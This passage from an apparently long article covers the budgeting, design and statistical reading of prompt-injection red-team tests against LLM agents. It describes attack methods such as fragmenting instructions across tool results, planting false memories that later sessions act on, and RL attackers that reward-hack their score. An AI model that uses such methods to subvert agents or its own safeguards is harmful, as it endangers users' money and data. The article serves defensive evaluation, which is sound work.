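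Progress can also come suddenly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, including Data Sentinel, which flags incoming text that stops a model from repeating a secret phrase. Against Data Sentinel, their reinforcement-learning attacker's attempts all scored badly at first. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Stopping during the flat period would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. Against other defences the score rose gradually, so the early results of one search are a poor guide to how long another needs.

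Running several shorter searches can be a better use of extra rollouts than extending one search. Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Results varied widely between runs, and they expect several independent searches to do better than one. With 800 rollouts for a scenario, four searches of 200 would probably find more than a single search of 800, unless the defence fails only late in a search.

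### Refining the first thing that works

Once an attack succeeds, the way to get another success with the fewest queries is to change it slightly. AutoDojo's design favors such small changes because each new injection normally has to build on earlier ones, and six rounds leave little time to abandon a promising idea and try a different one.

This suits a benchmark that measures attack success rate, because one working injection is enough for a case to count as a success. It is less useful to a tester who wants distinct findings.

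Training can narrow the range of attacks an attacker tries in the same way, as it did in GPT-Red's early runs against a single target. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker without also training the defender, it became better at breaking the model it practised on, worse at breaking others, and more likely to repeat one strategy. Their remedy was to train against many targets, which a team with only one agent to test can't do.

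Such a team can instead reserve places for unusual attacks. The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used groups candidates by length and by how different they are from the others, then keeps the best one in each group, so a weak but unusual attack can survive beside a strong, familiar one. They found that this worked better than a simpler evolutionary search in only a few settings, but they compared success rates. The benefit might be larger if they had counted distinct weaknesses.

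### Attacks that give no signal until they are complete

Attacks made of several parts are the hardest for a search to find. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, calls these multi-payload attacks and describes the parts as complementary instructions or data that the agent may meet together or over successive interactions. Each part can look harmless alone, so a tester who tries the parts one at a time will see only failures, even if the combination works.

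For example, suppose an attack has two parts, one in 20 versions of each part is good enough, and the attack succeeds only when both parts are. A search that sees only the final result needs an average of 400 attempts to find a working pair. If the tester could check each part separately, it would take about 20 attempts for each, or 40 in all. With three parts, the averages are 8,000 attempts using only the final result and 60 checking each part separately.

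Attackers can overcome this difficulty. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), an adaptive search split an instruction into fragments across separate tool results and optimised them together. The attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with about 8,000 tokens of unrelated text around the fragments and 47.6% with about 16,000. It also repeated the fragments and added text that encouraged the agent to combine information, so the results don't isolate the effect of splitting the instruction. They do show that testing each tool result alone can miss a practical attack.

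The parts of an attack can also be separated in time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks in which a document causes an assistant to save a false memory, which it retrieves and acts on in a later conversation. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) uses four sessions per attempt: one to plant the instruction, two ordinary ones, and one that should trigger it. The sessions must not share a conversation history, or the agent could read the original instruction again.

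If each session costs $1.43, one four-session attempt costs $5.72, and the 3,000 single-injection tests would cost $17,160. A failed attempt is also hard to learn from. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, plants the text once and judges success by the agent's actions and replies in a session, so a failure could mean that the agent never saved the text, saved it but didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it and ignored it.

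### Which partial rewards help

Rewarding progress guides the search before the whole attack works. Nasr and colleagues found this necessary even for ordinary injections, because the search is close to random guessing when the score records only success or failure. They gave their attacker the target's output and another model's score from 1 to 10.

But a reward for the wrong step can waste the budget. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises *Hidden in Memory*. On one model, up to 99.8% of attempts to plant a memory succeeded. When a later session retrieved the memory, the agent took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests. The success rate of the whole attack varied greatly with the model and the software that managed its memory.

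An attacker rewarded only for planting memories on the first model would have almost nothing left to learn. If a later session retrieved the memory 10% of the time and the agent acted on it in 75% of those cases, the full attack would succeed in about 7.5% of attempts. The search should then focus on improving retrieval, which a reward for planting doesn't measure.

The more reliable partial rewards measure steps that the attack requires and a program can check. For a poisoned memory, the program could check whether the text reached the model, whether the agent saved it, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. Giving credit for each step only after the previous one succeeds keeps the attacker from earning credit for easy steps out of order. Once planting works, the tester can use prefix replay to start from the trigger session,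 which takes one session per attempt instead of four. The finished attack still needs a complete run, because a change to the planted text can change what the agent saves.

Signs that the agent has adopted the attacker's goal are less reliable. In Syros and colleagues' main tests, the agent adopted the goal in 43 of 55 runs but completed it in only 18. In four of five runs of one attack, it began adding an eavesdropping connection to a code repository but never finished, probably because the form was long. Under a reward for adopting the goal, this attack would score as high as several that worked.

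An attacker can also exploit the score. When Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker for making a target phrase more probable, it learned to repeat the phrase many times. Language models tend to continue repetition, so this raised the score but revealed little about the defence.

### How large a budget should the attacker have?

Researchers disagree about whether tests should limit the attacker's budget at all. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should face an attacker who adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. They follow the practice in computer security, where evaluators assume that attackers know how a system works and have ample resources. They don't consider a defence secure if it fails after a day-long attack using a GPU cluster.

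A weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues achieved an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% against most of the 12 defences they tested, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attack. Their evolutionary search raised it to 96%.

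That search took a median of 37 queries to find its first success in the MetaSecAlign cases it broke, which is about $53 per case even at $1.43 per rollout. Across all combinations of model and defence, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, again counting only the cases the search broke. For MetaSecAlign, adapting the attack seems to have mattered more than spending heavily on it.

Ma and colleagues accept this work as a valuable worst-case test but object to using it as a standard benchmark. People helped develop some of the attacks, so other teams can't easily reproduce them or run them on every new system. The attackers could also see information that outsiders usually can't and that AutoDojo normally withholds, such as a defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning.

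They also point out that Nasr and colleagues tested no system-level defences, which restrict what an agent may do. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads outside content, because attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one such defence, CaMeL, kept AutoDojo's attack success rate at or below 1.8% on all five models, but GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 66.7% without it. A large attack budget doesn't guarantee broad coverage of defences or tasks. Nasr and colleagues also skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, while Ma and colleagues skipped the workspace tasks.

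The case for small budgets conflicts with an earlier paper by Nasr and colleagues. It criticises evaluations that run standard automated attacks with little computing power, because they make a defence look stronger than it is. Ma and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that an attacker with more rounds or better feedback might succeed where AutoDojo failed.

Against PIGuard, AutoDojo reached an attack success rate of 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models, tasks, feedback and budgets all differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of budget. But a company that saw only the 4.6% result would probably underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

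I think the two kinds of test answer different questions.

Testers use an open-ended budget to find out whether a determined attacker can break the defence at all. They use a low-budget, repeatable test to measure how much the defence protects against an ordinary outsider, and to compare it with another defence or last month's version. A successful attack in either test shows that the defence can be broken, but if the low-budget test finds none, an attacker with a larger budget may still succeed.

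A planner can use the value of what the agent controls to help decide how many rollouts to run. If one successful attack could steal $50,000, an attacker with a copy of the agent could spend up to that amount searching for it, enough for about 35,000 rollouts at $1.43 each. A test of 600 rollouts would be less than 2% the size of that search, though it might be enough for an assistant that can only read restaurant menus.

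### What human testers add

Nasr and colleagues also compared their automated search with more than 500 people who entered a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded on 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

The search had one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each scenario. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but many others failed. Against GPT-5 mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside content, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

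Automated attackers have improved since then, and GPT-Red outperformed the human attackers in the competition test described earlier. People may therefore no longer be better at wording attacks for a given scenario. But they can still question the scenario itself, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

The 3,000 tests in the opening example cover only the insertion points, goals and strategies that the tester thought to list. Someone who knows the product could use 50 of the 600 rollouts to test what the list misses, such as a shared calendar that nobody had counted as an insertion point. Those 50 rollouts would cost about $72, plus that person's time.

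## Reporting results and reading a search that found nothing

Suppose a red team uses its 600 rollouts on the bill-paying assistant, making 20 attempts on each of 30 test cases, and every attempt fails. The team can report an ASR of 0%, but readers can't tell from that number whether the assistant is hard to attack or the search was weak, so the report also has to describe the search.

### What a report should include

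The table lists ten things a reader needs to know, with example entries for this test. The costs use the earlier illustrative prices for the 50-step run with caching.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 600 full runs of the agent |
| Attempts per case | Up to 20 on each of 30 cases, stopping after a success |
| Tokens | Target: 1.62 billion read, 12 million written. Attacker and judge: 126 million read, 1.2 million written |
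| Money | $1,290, or $2.15 per attempt |
| Elapsed time | 15 hours, with ten copies of the environment running at once |
| Attacker | Model and version, its instructions, and the attacks it started from |
| Feedback | The full trajectory after each attempt, but no token probabilities |
| Environment | Mock inbox and bank, the agent's version, and the defences that were on |
| Repeats | Five full reruns of each success, on top of the 600 |
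| Counting rule | An attempt succeeds if money reaches the attacker's account. A case counts as broken if any attempt succeeds |

The ASR rises with the number of attempts per case even if the target stays the same, so a report has to state the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that two searches with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computing power, so the list also includes tokens and money.

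The rule for counting successes matters just as much. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts ASR at *k*, which needs only one success in *k* attempts, with a stricter rule that measures reliability by requiring all *k* attempts to succeed. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of success under the first rule and 3% under the second.

A report can avoid depending on one choice of *k* by giving the ASR at every number of attempts up to the limit. *Fair ASR* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, and adds the average number of target calls per case. A case that breaks on its fifth call counts as five, and a case that never breaks counts as the whole budget. Suppose a team makes up to 20 attempts on each of ten cases, and four cases break, on attempts 1, 2, 5 and 12. The ASR is 10% after one attempt, 30% after five and 40% after twenty, and the average number of calls is

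$$\frac{1+2+5+12+6\times 20}{10} = 14$$

Reporting the full curve takes no extra rollouts, because the team only has to record when each case first broke. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search would probably have broken more cases with a larger budget.

### What zero successes rule out

A search with no successes still puts a limit on the success rate. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

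$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

The bootstrap, a common way of calculating error bars, doesn't work when every attempt fails. It draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much they vary, but samples drawn only from failures are all the same. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, the bootstrap interval for a test with no successes ran from 0% to 0%, while the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

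For the 600 failed attempts on the bill-paying assistant, 3/*n* gives a bound of 0.5%. This is too low for new cases, because the attempts covered only 30 cases. If the team had happened to pick 30 hard ones, more attempts on each would not have revealed the easy ones. Treating each case as one trial gives a bound of 9.5% on the share of similar cases that the same search would break.

In an adaptive search, each attempt builds on the ones before it, so if the attacker starts from a poor idea, all 20 attempts on a case may fail for the same reason. To find out how often such a search fails by bad luck, the team has to repeat the whole search from the beginning. Even if ten independent searches all fail on a case, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

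The same arithmetic applies to published results that report no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed is about 2.3%, provided that the 129 are a fair sample of the scenarios the reader cares about and the attacker is the same.

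Changing the attacker or slightly rewording a request can completely change the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated how often several chat models would comply. For one request to the Phi-4 model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective paraphrase, which wasn't designed as an attack. A tester who sampled the original 100,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers and calculated an upper bound of 0.003%. That bound would have been correct for the original wording but far too low for the paraphrase.

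An attacker who learns from failures will look for this kind of gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. For each defence, it took the most successful attack of each type, then averaged the results. On a small Qwen model, the ASR was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences with a low ASR against fixed attacks had an ASR as high as 50% against adaptive ones.

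The size of that gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. They found the adaptive attacks too expensive to run on all 420, so they used 40 that they describe as vulnerable. Some of the rise may therefore come from those 40 cases being easier to attack. The small sample also limits the evidence for their own defence, which kept the ASR below 10% against each of six adaptive attacks. With 40 cases, that means at most three successes per attack, and three in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

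More attempts of the same kind don't solve this problem. Another 2,400 failures would lower the bill-paying team's figure from 0.5% to 0.1%, but they would give no information about an attacker who writes different emails, or about the insertion points and strategies that the budget left untested.

### Why a single average misleads

A search that finds some successes can be misread too. Suppose half the cases have a 20% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average is about 10%, and if every case had that chance, a few dozen attempts would break nearly all of them. The table compares this pooled prediction with the true ASR.

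| Attempts per case | Predicted from the average | True ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 82% |

After about 20 attempts, nearly all the easy cases have broken and progress almost stops. A team that looked only at the average would expect to break 90% of cases in 22 attempts, when it would take about 1,600. A team that saw the curve flatten near 50% might wrongly conclude that the remaining cases were safe.

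Real results, such as the Fable 5.1 coding test described earlier, show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the ASR was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. The pooled prediction would have been 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100.

A better prediction lets the success chance vary from case to case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and uses a small test to estimate the ASR at larger budgets. It also proposes reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR, such as 50% or 90%. In the example above, reaching 50% would take about 18 attempts and reaching 90% would take about 1,600, which shows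 the difference between easy and hard cases far better than the 10% average does.

But the curve can also be wrong. A simple beta distribution with an average of 4.7% gives

$$\text{ASR at } k = \frac{k}{k+20.3}$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, this predicts 33% at ten attempts, almost exactly the measured figure, but 83% at 100 attempts, where the measured figure was 63%. The benchmark seems to have had more very hard cases than the curve implies. *Depth, Not Breadth* found the same problem with jailbreaks. Some requests worked on nearly every attempt and many others rarely worked, so a single beta distribution didn't fit, and the study had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of success. In the *Statistical Estimation* tests, though, the remaining errors were more often underestimates. A planner should therefore treat any prediction well beyond the largest number of attempts tested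 as a rough guess.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A company also wants to know what will happen after release, when the agent may read millions of emails instead of a few hundred. If each email has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million emails is 63%. No affordable test would directly detect a per-email failure rate that low.

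Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast these failures from a much smaller test. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They convert this to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and look at the share of queries *S*(ψ) that score above each value. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share tends to fall along a straight line:

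$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extending it gives an estimate of how risky the worst query in a larger deployment will be.

For example, suppose one test email in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in emails shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, the worst of 10,000 emails will have about a 0.2% chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

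Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

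They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100 in the risk they uncovered, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. The advantage is modest, but the forecast needs only a small sample from each attacking model.

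Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, with queries from the same source as the test set. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or users whose requests change over time. Most of their tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. They also tested whether models would choose actions such as seeking power, but used multiple-choice questions instead of agents with tools.

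The forecast would cost far more for an agent, because a tester usually has to estimate *p* by running the same case many times. Running 1,000 cases 100 times each would take 100,000 rollouts, or $143,000 at $1.43 per rollout. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest, which would avoid much of this cost.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 prompts.

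A forecast can fail when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set. If one email in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The forecast then describes only the ordinary emails. Attackers make this worse, because they will send a dangerous kind of email more often once they discover that it works.

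Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on an agent trained by reinforcement learning to cross a grid while avoiding traps. They believe this is the forecast's first use outside language models. They made the traps rare enough that the test set would often miss them. Training the agent to make its worst failures easier to predict cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. However, a small grid has little in common with an inbox or a browser, and nobody appears to have tested the forecast on injections against language-model agents.

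Two other methods, like the one from Reichherzer and colleagues described earlier, deliberately make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave more harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Both methods need access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and the largest model in the second study had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Errors in the correction also multiply with every token, so long rollouts would be much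 harder to handle.

### How developers report their budgets

OpenAI's main result for GPT-5.6 is an attack success rate (ASR) below 4% under attack from GPT-Red, its trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues ran this test on a copy of the scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition. They expect real attackers to succeed less often because the test used no system-level mitigations (protections outside the model).

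The 4% is an average over attempts, and the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could eventually break may be much higher. If the average were exactly 4% and each scenario got 25 independent attempts, the share broken at least once could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on how the successes were spread across scenarios.

GPT-5.6's resistance also varies widely between sets of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, the model resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on harder sets, which included the strongest GPT-Red attacks and task types excluded from training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split in results OpenAI added to the model's system card in August, with low failure rates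 for direct attacks through chat and higher ones for attacks through tools.

Because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, a different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6-Terra, though on different tasks.

Anthropic more often gives results by number of attempts. The next table collects some of its figures from the two Decoder articles, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, VentureBeat's coverage of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and coverage of the June card for Claude Fable 5 by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog. The rows use different tests and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the models.

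| Model and test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, no extra safeguards | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |

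In the two Opus 4.6 tests without safeguards, the attack success rate depended heavily on the agent's task. At 200 attempts, it was 0% in a restricted coding environment and 78.6% when the model operated a computer through its screen. A company that uses the model to fill in web forms would learn very little from the coding result.

The successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test were all on Claude Opus 4.8, as noted earlier, so the gap of over 20 times between the two Fable rows doesn't show that the newer model did worse. Digital Applied gives a rate of only 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in June. The attacker, the scenarios or the safeguards had probably changed between the two tests, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

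Anthropic's more recent summaries compare each model with earlier ones. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need. The table is already out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That model's card also covers prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

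In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, several automated attackers repeatedly revise a malicious email based on the agent's responses, and Google then measures how often the finished attacks succeed. Google makes the attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable the system is. It doesn't appear to have published success rates by number of attempts for its current Gemini models, so customers can't compare them with Anthropic's models on that measure.

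A customer choosing between two models therefore has to test both with the same attacker, feedback, tasks and number of attempts. With 600 rollouts, each model gets 300. If no attack succeeds on either, the bound for each is 1% at best, and the test gives no reason to prefer one.
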